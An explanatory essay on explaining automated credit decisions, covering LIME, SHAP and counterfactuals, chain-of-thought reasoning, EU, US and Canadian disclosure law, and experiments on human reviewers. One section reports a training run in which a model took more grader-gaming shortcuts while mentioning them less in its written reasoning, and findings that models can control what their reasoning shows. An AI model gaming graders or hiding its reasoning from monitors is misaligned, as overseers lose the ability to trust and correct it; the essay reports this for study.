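The theorems apply even to a bank that is trying its best to explain, whereas Bordt and colleagues consider one that is not. They distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing from the explanation, from adversarial ones, where interests conflict. An engineer debugging a model benefits from an accurate picture of it and can try several methods to get one, but a bank facing an applicant who may allege discrimination benefits from an explanation that is hard to challenge.

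The bank also makes every choice that the explanation depends on, including the model, the method, the settings and the reference group. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual in the German Credit data, a standard research dataset with 20 inputs per person. They also computed one person's SHAP shares twice in an artificial example with two groups, which could stand for men and women. Changing the reference group from the person's own group to the whole population moved almost the entire attribution from one input to another. An applicant's lawyer could object to the bank's choice but could not identify the correct explanation, because none exists.

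Reputation offers refused applicants little protection against inaccurate explanations. An expert has a reason to be careful with someone who depends on their explanations for years, because that person will notice when they keep turning out wrong. A refused applicant typically gets only one letter, which is too few to reveal such a pattern.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations of single decisions are unsuitable for disputes, and that an outside examiner who can run the model should ignore the explanations and test its decisions directly. They argue from what a bank could do and would gain by doing, and did not study what banks actually do. Their argument is also stronger against attributions than against counterfactuals, because a counterfactual can be checked by rerunning the model and attributions have no equivalent test. If a rerun confirms that a lower debt would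 have secured the loan, the counterfactual is true, even if the bank chose it for self-serving reasons. The applicant's complaint would then be about what the bank left out, such as the disputed payment, and requiring the bank to disclose that too would partly address the complaint.

A regulator could limit the bank's choices by prescribing a method and a reference group, but the bank would still choose the model. On the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another. If both types predict equally well, an examiner would struggle to argue that the bank should have used the other one.

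Explanations can also be deliberately deceptive. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, that researchers have made both LIME and SHAP produce fair-looking explanations for models that discriminate. An explanation that never mentions race therefore does not prove that race played no part in the model's decision.

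### Using a model that people can read

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin responded to such problems by calling for an end to post-hoc explanation of opaque models and for the use of interpretable models instead. An interpretable model needs no separate approximation that could be unfaithful to it, and no one has to choose an explanation method. For example, LIME and SHAP both misrepresented the 26-point rule, but the bank could have printed the rule itself. The applicant would then have learned that either repaying 1,000 or correcting the payment record was enough, and that doing both would gain nothing more.

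Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to escape much of their criticism, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this where the parties have opposed interests. A bank that publishes its formula still decides which inputs go into it. Models that add up a separate contribution from each input look as easy to follow as the original loan formula, but people can read them only if the parts are small as well as separate. SHAP recovers the contributions exactly, yet Günther and colleagues proved that it is uninformative even for these models if each contribution may come from a tree of unlimited depth.

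An explanation that is true to the model is not necessarily true to the world. Bordt and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model that has data on age but not on smoking. The model might have relied on age when smoking caused the disease, and no explanation of the model could mention smoking. A doctor could read the whole explanation and still learn the wrong cause. Even a faithful explanation may not prove that a particular decision was wrong.

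Some AI systems have no readable substitute. A decision tree can score a loan application, but it cannot read a claimant's letter or draft a reply, as a large language model (LLM) can. Leonelli writes that "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree" and proposes confining the LLM to reading and writing. For a welfare claim, the LLM would extract facts such as income, residency and employment status. A Bayesian network, a diagram that links related facts and attaches a probability to each link, would then draw a conclusion from them, and experts could inspect and amend the network. The LLM would then put the result into prose.

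Leonelli identifies the translation from ordinary language into the network's fixed categories as the weak point. If the language model records a part-time carer as unemployed, the network will reason correctly from a false premise. The network can send contradictory facts back for another reading, but it would probably miss a mistake that is consistent with everything else. The proposal is still a design with unsolved problems, so most people who oversee language models have to work with the explanations those models produce themselves.

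### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read it, and because it comes before the answer, it looks more like a record of the decision than LIME's reconstruction does, but it can leave out factors that affected the answer. This is because a model can also work things out in its internal calculations without putting them into words. For example, a model that screens loan applications might write a sensible explanation about income and debt when the applicant's postcode had changed the result.

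A model's written reasoning seems to reflect its computation more closely when the model needs that reasoning to complete the task. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, describes a study by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind that found this, contrary to earlier results. The finding makes sense because a model cannot easily leave out a step it has to write down. It is less reassuring for routine screening, where a model can probably refuse a loan without needing to write out its reasoning, so any reasoning it does write could omit the real reason.

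Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and its behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's approach to safety for its Gemini 4 Argon model. The full account, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), analyzes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (satisfying the automatic grader without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

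Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would have thought that training was fixing the problem. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run with the penalty was a single small one, and even at its end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts it took. A shortcut mentioned in written reasoning is therefore still a good reason to investigate, but the absence of a mention is weak evidence that the model took none. Similarly, a bank that trained its screening model never to mention postcodes could end up with a model that still used them.

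Developers may not know how much control a model has over its reasoning. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning shows, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested new models and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

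The bank can check the written reasoning the same way it checks a counterfactual. It can change only the postcode on an application and run it again several times, because a language model's answers can vary. If refusals become approvals much more often than chance would explain, the postcode affected the decision, whether or not the written reasoning mentions it.

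## Legal duties to explain a decision

Only the bank can rerun its model, so what a refused applicant learns about it depends largely on what the law requires the bank to disclose. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and a new Consumer Credit Directive and the AI Act of 2024 add duties. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has required lenders to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. A Colorado statute and a Canadian government directive cover decisions well beyond credit.

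| Duty | Who must explain | To whom | About what | Who enforces it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The organisation that makes an automated decision | The affected person, on request | The logic of the decision and its consequences | Data protection authorities, courts | 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | The consumer, on request | The credit assessment, including the logic of any automated part | National authorities, courts | 20 November 2026 |
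| AI Act, Article 13 | The developer | The deployer | What the system can do, its limits, how to interpret outputs | Market surveillance authorities | December 2027 for credit scoring |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The developer, through the system's design | The reviewer | What a person needs in order to understand and override the system | Market surveillance authorities | December 2027 for credit scoring |
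| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The affected person, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Market surveillance authorities, courts | Unclear; in practice probably December 2027 |
| ECOA | The lender | The applicant | The specific main reasons for a refusal | Applicants in court, federal agencies | 1970s |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The deployer | The affected person | An adverse outcome and the system's part in it | The state attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
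| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The federal department | The affected person | How and why it made the decision | The Treasury Board | 2020 |

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions if it needs them for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if the law permits them with suitable safeguards. Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation normally has a month to reply. If it refuses, the person can sue or complain to the data protection authority, which can order disclosure and impose a fine. In 2023 the Berlin authority fined a bank 300,000 euros for failing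 to tell a customer why its software had rejected a credit card application.

The word "solely" long made these rights hard to use against credit agencies. SCHUFA, the largest in Germany, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to pay. Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that it has files on more than 68 million people. When a refused applicant asked the bank for an explanation, the bank would say that the score came from SCHUFA, and SCHUFA would say that the bank had made the decision. The lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026) calls this organised irresponsibility in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*. Workday tried much the same defence when job seekers sued it over its screening software.

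The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed most of this gap in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. vzbv (2026), the German federation of consumer organisations, regards the judgment as a clear gain for consumers because the agency that knows how the score was calculated must now explain it.

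If an agency gives the loan applicant a score of 38 and the bank refuses everyone below 45, the agency has made the decision for the purposes of Article 22. If a loan officer instead reads the payslips, talks to the applicant and sometimes lends to people with a score of 38, the bank has probably made the decision, and not solely by automated means. Many banks will fall between these two cases, and an outsider can't easily tell how much weight an officer gives to a score.

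Germany has since used the exception for decisions that the law permits. The new § 37a of its data protection act, which took effect on 20 November 2026, allows decisions based on scores under certain conditions. The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of the German data protection authorities, stresses in *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026) that the section is only an exception to the ban in Article 22 and that an agency still needs a separate legal basis for processing the data. § 37a should not weaken the right to an explanation, since Article 15(1)(h) covers permitted automated decisions as well as forbidden ones.

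### What a meaningful explanation contains

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that the agency had failed to give her meaningful information, and the administrative court in Vienna had to enforce that decision. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, reports that the Vienna court thought she should receive at least the data behind the score, the mathematical formula and the concrete values used in her case. The court asked the CJEU what the agency had to do.

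The CJEU ruled on this in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the credit agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it.

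Some national courts had accepted much less disclosure. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) cites a 2023 ruling by the Amsterdam court of appeal that a company has to disclose only the weights it uses across all cases. Those weights would not have shown CK how the agency had used her own data.

Giving the refused applicant only the original loan formula would probably not meet the CJEU's standard, even though the formula is short. The letter attributing the refusal to a debt "too high for your income" would also fail, because the bank never compared the applicant's debt with their income. A feature attribution would identify the right data, but the applicant would still have to work out how a change in that data would have affected the decision.

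An explanation along these lines would probably pass:

"We used your monthly income of 2,400, your debts of 9,000 and one missed payment. Income raises the score, while debts and missed payments lower it. We would have lent to you if your debts had been 5,500 or less, if your income had been 3,100 or more, or if you had not missed a payment, with everything else unchanged."

The CJEU recommends counterfactuals but does not require them, so a bank might mention only the debt. That explanation would be true, but it ought to break the rule because it omits a piece of data that the bank used.

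The duty to explain the procedure "actually applied" is harder to meet when nobody can interpret the model. LIME and SHAP can both give misleading explanations of such a model, and the CJEU did not specify which methods are accurate enough. The GDPR may give a bank that cannot describe its own procedure a reason to choose a simpler model.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

The bank might object that the sample explanation would expose its formula. A competitor who guessed that the score changes linearly with income and debt could combine the two thresholds to work out that anyone with one missed payment needs an income of at least 1,300 plus a fifth of their debts. The competitor would still not know the exact rule for people with no missed payments or with two.

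Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a bank that raises this objection must give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the bank's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The authority might, for example, let the bank withhold the income threshold but require it to disclose the role of the missed payment. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal another person's data.

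The CJEU also ruled out national laws, such as the one Austria had, that as a rule deny access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The judgment still allows some material to be withheld from the applicant, who then cannot point out mistakes in it. The authority has to find them instead, which requires staff who understand the model.

German agencies had relied on a 2014 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court. Blasek (2025) recounts that the court, applying the data protection law of the time, treated the score formula, the weights and the choice of comparison groups as trade secrets that outweighed the individual's interest in transparency. The court returned to the subject in October 2026.

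### The German ruling of October 2026

Four people asked SCHUFA to explain their scores. It sent each of them the data on file and a table of the scores it had supplied to companies over the previous twelve months. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the tables also listed the types of data used and the risk of default that SCHUFA associated with each. The claimants wanted to know how the method turned these into a score. The higher regional court in Dresden largely agreed with them, but on 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside its judgments where they went against SCHUFA. The Dresden court must now hear all four cases again, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026).

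SCHUFA celebrated the outcome as a victory, but the court's written reasons are less favourable to it. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes them. If a score really determined whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse simply by calling the method a trade secret. In the loan example, an agency would have to explain how badly it rated the missed payment and how much weight it gave that rating relative to the applicant's income.

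Claimants have difficulty showing that a score was decisive because they cannot see how the bank made its decision. The court eased that burden. Hubrig explains that if SCHUFA supplied a score and the company refused the contract shortly afterwards, a court may presume that the score caused the refusal. The judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

Someone who has not been refused gets much less of an explanation. Besides the scores it sells, SCHUFA calculates a "base score" that only the consumer sees, and the court questioned whether Article 15(1)(h) covers it. Hubrig objects that people can now see how the system works only after it has harmed them, which turns a right of democratic control into a way of limiting damage. The objection is strong for an advocacy group that wants to find a faulty rule before anyone is denied a flat because of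 it. The court's reading of the GDPR is still easy to defend, because the right to an explanation of the logic is tied to automated decisions, and no decision is based on a score that nobody uses. But the article requires the information "at least" in those cases, which leaves some room for a broader reading.

The dispute concerns scores from 2023. In March 2026, SCHUFA began using a new method that it presents as more transparent, but the ruling still matters for the new scores because it interprets the GDPR rather than the old formula.

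### What lenders owe under the new EU rules

Under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, consumers can ask a lender for an explanation whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. They no longer have to show that a score was decisive, and the right applies even if a loan officer took part in the decision. The explanation must be clear and comprehensible, and must include the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also give their own view and ask a person at the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

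EU countries had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026). The rules apply from 20 November 2026. In Germany they also cover small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers (Verbraucherzentrale NRW, *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*). The right is too new for courts to have settled its meaning. Górski points out that the "logic" of an assessment could mean anything from a notice that the bank used AI to a full set of formulas. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment is the obvious guide, since the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's. A bank that buys its scores from an agency will also need enough information from the agency to explain them.

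The AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems most heavily, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, the developer must make a high-risk system clear enough for the deployer to interpret its outputs, and supply instructions that describe its limits. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that a reviewer can understand it, notice when it goes wrong and override it. These duties do not apply to the bank's fraud detector, because the Act's high-risk list leaves out systems that detect financial fraud.

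These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Credit scoring will count as high-risk only from December 2027, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026), so the developer of a credit model does not yet have to comply with Article 13 or 14. Other parts of the Act already apply, including the ban on social scoring, the practice of rating people by their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in unrelated situations.

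Article 86 gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. An applicant who relied on this right before December 2027 would probably lose, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define these are in the postponed chapter. A lawyer could still argue that the right has applied since August 2026, because Article 86 is in the chapter on remedies, which was not postponed.

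Górski argues that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring even after that date, because its third paragraph limits it to cases where EU law does not already provide the same right, and Article 18(8) of the directive provides it for consumer credit. The argument is convincing for ordinary consumer loans, but it does not exclude all credit scoring. A self-employed plumber who borrows to buy a work van is not acting as a consumer, so the directive does not apply. If a loan officer made a genuine decision with the aid of a score, the GDPR's right to an explanation may not apply either. Article 86 could still give the plumber a right to an explanation, because it requires only that the bank based its decision on the system's output and that the effect on the plumber was serious enough.

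### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

A developer preparing for December 2027 has to choose an explanation method that satisfies phrases such as "clear and meaningful". Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to make that choice systematic in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties and decided which properties each article of the Act demands. For Article 86, they required an explanation to name only inputs that influenced the output, name all of them, stay stable when the input changes slightly, and be short. They counted resistance to deliberate manipulation as a partial requirement, with half the weight of the others.

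Their formula divides each rating by 5, takes a weighted average within each of three categories, and then averages the categories:

Score = (faithfulness + robustness + brevity) / 3

Anchors, which explains an output with a short rule, scored 1 for stability and 3 for resistance to manipulation. Its robustness is therefore (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33. The table gives the results for four methods, including DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals.

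| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranked first for Articles 13 and 14. Sovrano and colleagues suggest using it as the main evidence and adding simpler rules or counterfactuals for readers who need them.

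SHAP has a perfect mark for faithfulness, but for the 26-point rule it named the right inputs while understating what correcting either one would achieve. The rating measures whether a method finds the inputs that matter, whereas the CJEU also wanted people to learn what a change would have done. DiCE shows this directly but loses marks because its counterfactuals vary between runs. If one run suggests a lower debt and another a higher income, both may be true, and the applicant might well want to know both.

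The ratings are a matter of judgement. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for first estimates, then revised every one after consulting the literature. They found that the leading methods kept their ranking when the legal weights changed by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings in the same way. They present the scores as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance. They also left out interpretable models that make the decision themselves, which may be the easiest way to comply for loan decisions.

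### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders must explain a refusal of credit whether or not a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A refusal must come with the specific main reasons or a notice that the applicant can request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. An applicant who is not given proper reasons can sue for damages, including up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and federal agencies can also take action.

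The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. It suggests that the lender could choose them by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed, and reporting the factors on which the applicant fell furthest behind. In the loan example, the refused applicant was 8 points behind the average applicant on debt, 8 on the missed payment and 6 on income, so the lender could list all three. Compared with someone who passed on an income of 2,000, the refused applicant scored more points for income, so income would drop off the list. Both lists would be lawful, which leaves the lender some of the freedom that worried Bordt and colleagues.

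Under American law, a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For the missed payment, "Delinquent credit obligations" could be enough, without saying that the bank would have lent if the payment had been made. American law therefore requires less explanation than the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, but lenders must give every refused applicant an explanation, or at least notice of the right to one, without waiting for a request.

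In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance on how these rules apply to AI, telling lenders that the complexity of an algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In 2023 it added that they could not tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form if that reason was inaccurate. One reason on the form, "excessive obligations in relation to income", is almost the same as the incorrect one in the loan example's letter. The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The withdrawal did not change the statute or Regulation B, so the letter would still be unlawful, but lenders have lost a clear statement of how the regulator would treat it.

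Colorado will extend a duty to explain beyond credit. SB 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, replaces the state's 2024 AI law and covers important decisions in areas such as employment, housing and lending. A business that uses an automated system in such a decision must explain an adverse outcome to the person affected. That person can ask the business to correct wrong data and have a human review the result. The state attorney general will enforce the law.

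### Explanation or justification

Górski thinks much of this effort is misdirected. Developers created tools such as LIME and SHAP to find faults in their models, and lawyers who saw the tools' output in earlier studies did not know how to interpret it. Górski calls it a "regulatory fiction" when a company hands such output to a consumer and claims to have complied with the law. Consumers need a justification that sets out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that leads from them to the decision.

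Górski's main argument rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how people reach a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge gives the parties reasons that they can examine and challenge on appeal, and nobody expects the judge to disclose the mood or neural activity behind the decision. A judge who relies on an expert must do more than report the expert's conclusion, and Górski would hold a bank that relies on a credit agency to the same standard. The European guidelines he cites similarly call for an explanation of why the data are relevant as well as how the organisation used them.

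He is right that a technically perfect explanation, such as the exact weight of a missed payment, can leave the applicant with nothing to argue about. But a justification can be well argued and still have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose the bank's model refuses people because of their postcode, while its letters give sound reasons about debt. The applicant pays off the debt and is refused again without knowing why, and anyone the postcode rule discriminates against never finds out. A judge's published reasons at least guide later cases and can lead to a reversal on appeal, but the bank's letters don't change the model, which will go on using the postcode. This is why the CJEU requires explanations to describe the principles "actually applied" and Regulation B requires them to give the factors actually scored. Sovrano and colleagues likewise treat faithfulness as a requirement of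 every AI Act provision they examined.

The two positions are closer than Górski's title suggests. He would let technical methods supply material for a justification, perhaps one drafted by a language model constrained by logical rules. That makes faithfulness more important, because a language model can write a persuasive justification from a false premise.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions, such as those about benefits or visas. A department must assess how much harm the system could do and assign it one of four impact levels. At the lowest level, general answers on a website can be enough. At the second, people who receive an unfavourable decision can request an explanation, and at the top two levels the department must send one with every refusal. The explanation must describe the system's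 role, the data, the criteria and the output, justify the decision by giving the main factors behind it, and tell the person how to challenge it. The directive is an internal government rule, so the Treasury Board, which oversees the federal administration, deals with departments that ignore it. Someone who wants a court to overturn a decision has to use ordinary administrative law.

Under a rule like Canada's, the bank would have to tell the applicant that the missed payment made the difference and justify taking off 8 points for it. The formula shows that the missed payment made the difference, but to justify the 8 points, the bank would need evidence from its past loans that people who miss one payment are that much less likely to repay.

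## What explanations do for the people who review AI outputs

Article 14 of the AI Act is based on the idea that a person who watches a system's outputs can catch the bad ones. At the bank, this person is the loan officer, who sees a score of 38 and a recommendation to refuse the loan. To correct a mistake, the officer has to notice that the output is doubtful, understand how the system reached it, judge that it is wrong, and override it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening.

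An explanation could help with most of this. An officer with a long queue of applications needs a reason to stop at this one, such as a warning that the model was trained on few similar applicants. A feature attribution then points to the debt and the missed payment, which the officer can check to judge whether the refusal is wrong. If a bank statement shows that the payment arrived on time, the refusal was a mistake. The explanation also gives the officer a reason for the override to write in the file, but the officer still needs the authority and time to depart from the score.

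People often fail before they get that far. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, and psychologists documented it in aviation long before current AI systems existed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) distinguishes two forms. People may miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow its advice even though the evidence in front of them contradicts it.

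### Reviewers and discriminatory advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they followed both kinds of advice equally often. If they had been filtering out discrimination, they would have rejected more of the discriminatory advice. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions, but not bias by nationality.

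The reported results compare fair advice with discriminatory advice. They are good evidence that human review alone does not stop discrimination, but they provide no evidence on whether explanations would have helped, because they do not compare explained advice with unexplained advice.

*When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) tested explanations with 294 people who played hiring managers. Each person chose between two candidates 20 times alone, 20 times with a supposed AI's recommendation, and 20 times alone again. In each round, 14 of the 20 pairs had one man and one woman. For those pairs, the AI always recommended the man in two of the four groups and always the woman in the other two. One of the two groups in which it favoured men, and one of the two in which it favoured women, also saw counterfactual explanations, for example that the AI would have recommended candidate B if B's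 education score had been higher.

Participants followed the advice about 70% of the time when the candidates were comparable, and the explanations made no significant difference. Only eight people mentioned any systematic bias in answer to an optional question about the tool, though a few more may have noticed it without mentioning it.

The explanations could hardly have exposed the bias, because they were false. The recommendation depended only on gender, so a higher education score would not have changed it. Like the bank's letter about a debt "too high for your income", the explanations gave a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the actual rule. A truthful explanation would have exposed this system at once, but a system that discriminates through a stand-in such as postcode can give true reasons that look innocent. The number of recommendations for each gender is harder to disguise.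 If each candidate had an even chance, a system would favour the same gender in all 14 pairs only about once in 8,000 tries. A reviewer checking for discrimination therefore needs a running tally of recommendations as well as the reasons for each one.

The explanations did seem to affect participants' later choices. In the last round, people who had seen unexplained advice leaned towards the gender the AI had favoured, while people who had seen explanations leaned the other way. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the second group was reacting against the advice, and warn that this may only replace one bias with another. The result comes from a subsample of 130 participants, with roughly 30 in each group, so it needs to be replicated before it is used to design hiring tools.

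*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of telling reviewers about the bias directly. The researchers asked 48 Americans without special expertise to grant or deny parole. The profiles came from records of COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and were rearranged so that race and sex did not predict reoffending. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart showing how biased the AI was and against which ethnic group.

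The researchers measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, and between men and women. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points, and the gap expected by chance for someone who treats both groups alike and gets 60% of decisions right.

| | Alone | With advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
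| Gap by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from luck | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made people's decisions significantly fairer than when they decided alone, and marginally fairer than when they had unexplained advice. The last row gives reason to doubt this. Someone who judges only four candidates from each group will often do better on one group by chance, and such gaps shrink with more decisions. The reported gaps shrink in much the same way. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not distort the results, but it is still hard to attribute the improvement to the chart when chance could have produced it.

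The chart did not significantly reduce automation bias either. Participants agreed with 58.9% of the plain recommendations and 56.6% of those that came with a chart. There was little bias to reduce, because the recommendations were simulated and right only half the time, so someone who ignored them would have agreed with about 50%. Overall accuracy stayed near 60%, and the chart lowered the tool's usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100.

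### Whether reviewers read and understand explanations

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, had assumed that their 283 participants would read the AI's explanations. The participants predicted which university students would drop out. They saw a student's grades, debts and family background, made a first choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. Some got no explanation, while others got a feature attribution shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

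Participants spent less than five seconds on this second stage in 44.8% of cases. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation to test attention, and 87% of the people tested failed.

This was less careless than it sounds, because the hidden instruction came with the easiest student, for whom the AI agreed with everybody's first choice. People generally spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them, and quick decisions were no less accurate than slow ones. Skipping the explanation when the AI agrees saves effort, but reviewers who do this will rarely discover a mistake that they and the AI both make.

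In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, close to the AI's own 73%. Text explanations were the most persuasive. Among people with no experience of AI who saw one, 77% gave up a wrong answer when the AI was right, but 73% gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. The researchers compared these subgroups without a formal test, so the exact percentages matter less than the overall pattern. Fluent text persuaded inexperienced people almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

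In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand a system better when its explanations are more accurate. Two hundred participants predicted whether a simulated AI would put wavy lines in class A or class B. The AI classified each line by a single peak or dip, and a heatmap marked its location with an accuracy that varied across four groups. The marking covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch, and the rest fell on the neighbouring stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without feedback.

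| Accuracy of the marking | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, the drop from 85% to 70% made a clear difference, and the drop from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. Improving an explanation method from poor to mediocre may therefore do nothing for the people who read its explanations.

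Even with perfect marking, only some participants predicted very well. Others stayed near chance, and only 14 of the 51 in that group could say what the AI was detecting. Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the marking was fully correct, so satisfaction surveys are a poor way to find out whether reviewers understand a system. The lines were designed to mean nothing outside the experiment. A loan officer knows what debt is and would probably do better, though such knowledge can also make a false explanation sound plausible.

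### When an explanation is worth checking

Across many such experiments, explanations add little on average. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis of 27 articles, Haag (2026) found that people with explained AI advice did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people with unexplained advice. The second comparison covers 7,706 participants. The type of explanation (attribution, counterfactual or similar examples) made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

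A small average effect can hide effects in opposite directions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the value of AI support depends on the task, and Cau and Spano (2025) found that it also depends on the person. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of single cases led people who dislike effortful thinking to rely on the AI less, and people who enjoy effortful thinking to rely on it more. Perhaps those who enjoy thinking put their effort into making sense of the explanations.

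Much of the pattern makes sense if an explanation helps when checking it takes less effort than redoing the task and the reviewer has knowledge that the model lacks.

The loan officer can check "one missed payment" against a bank statement, which is much quicker than assessing the whole application. Checking whether 8 points is the right deduction would require a study of past loans, which no officer can do while an applicant waits. Green points out that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. An explanation that gives the officer nothing easy to check helps neither a careful officer, who will start again from the payslips, nor a hurried one, who will accept the score.

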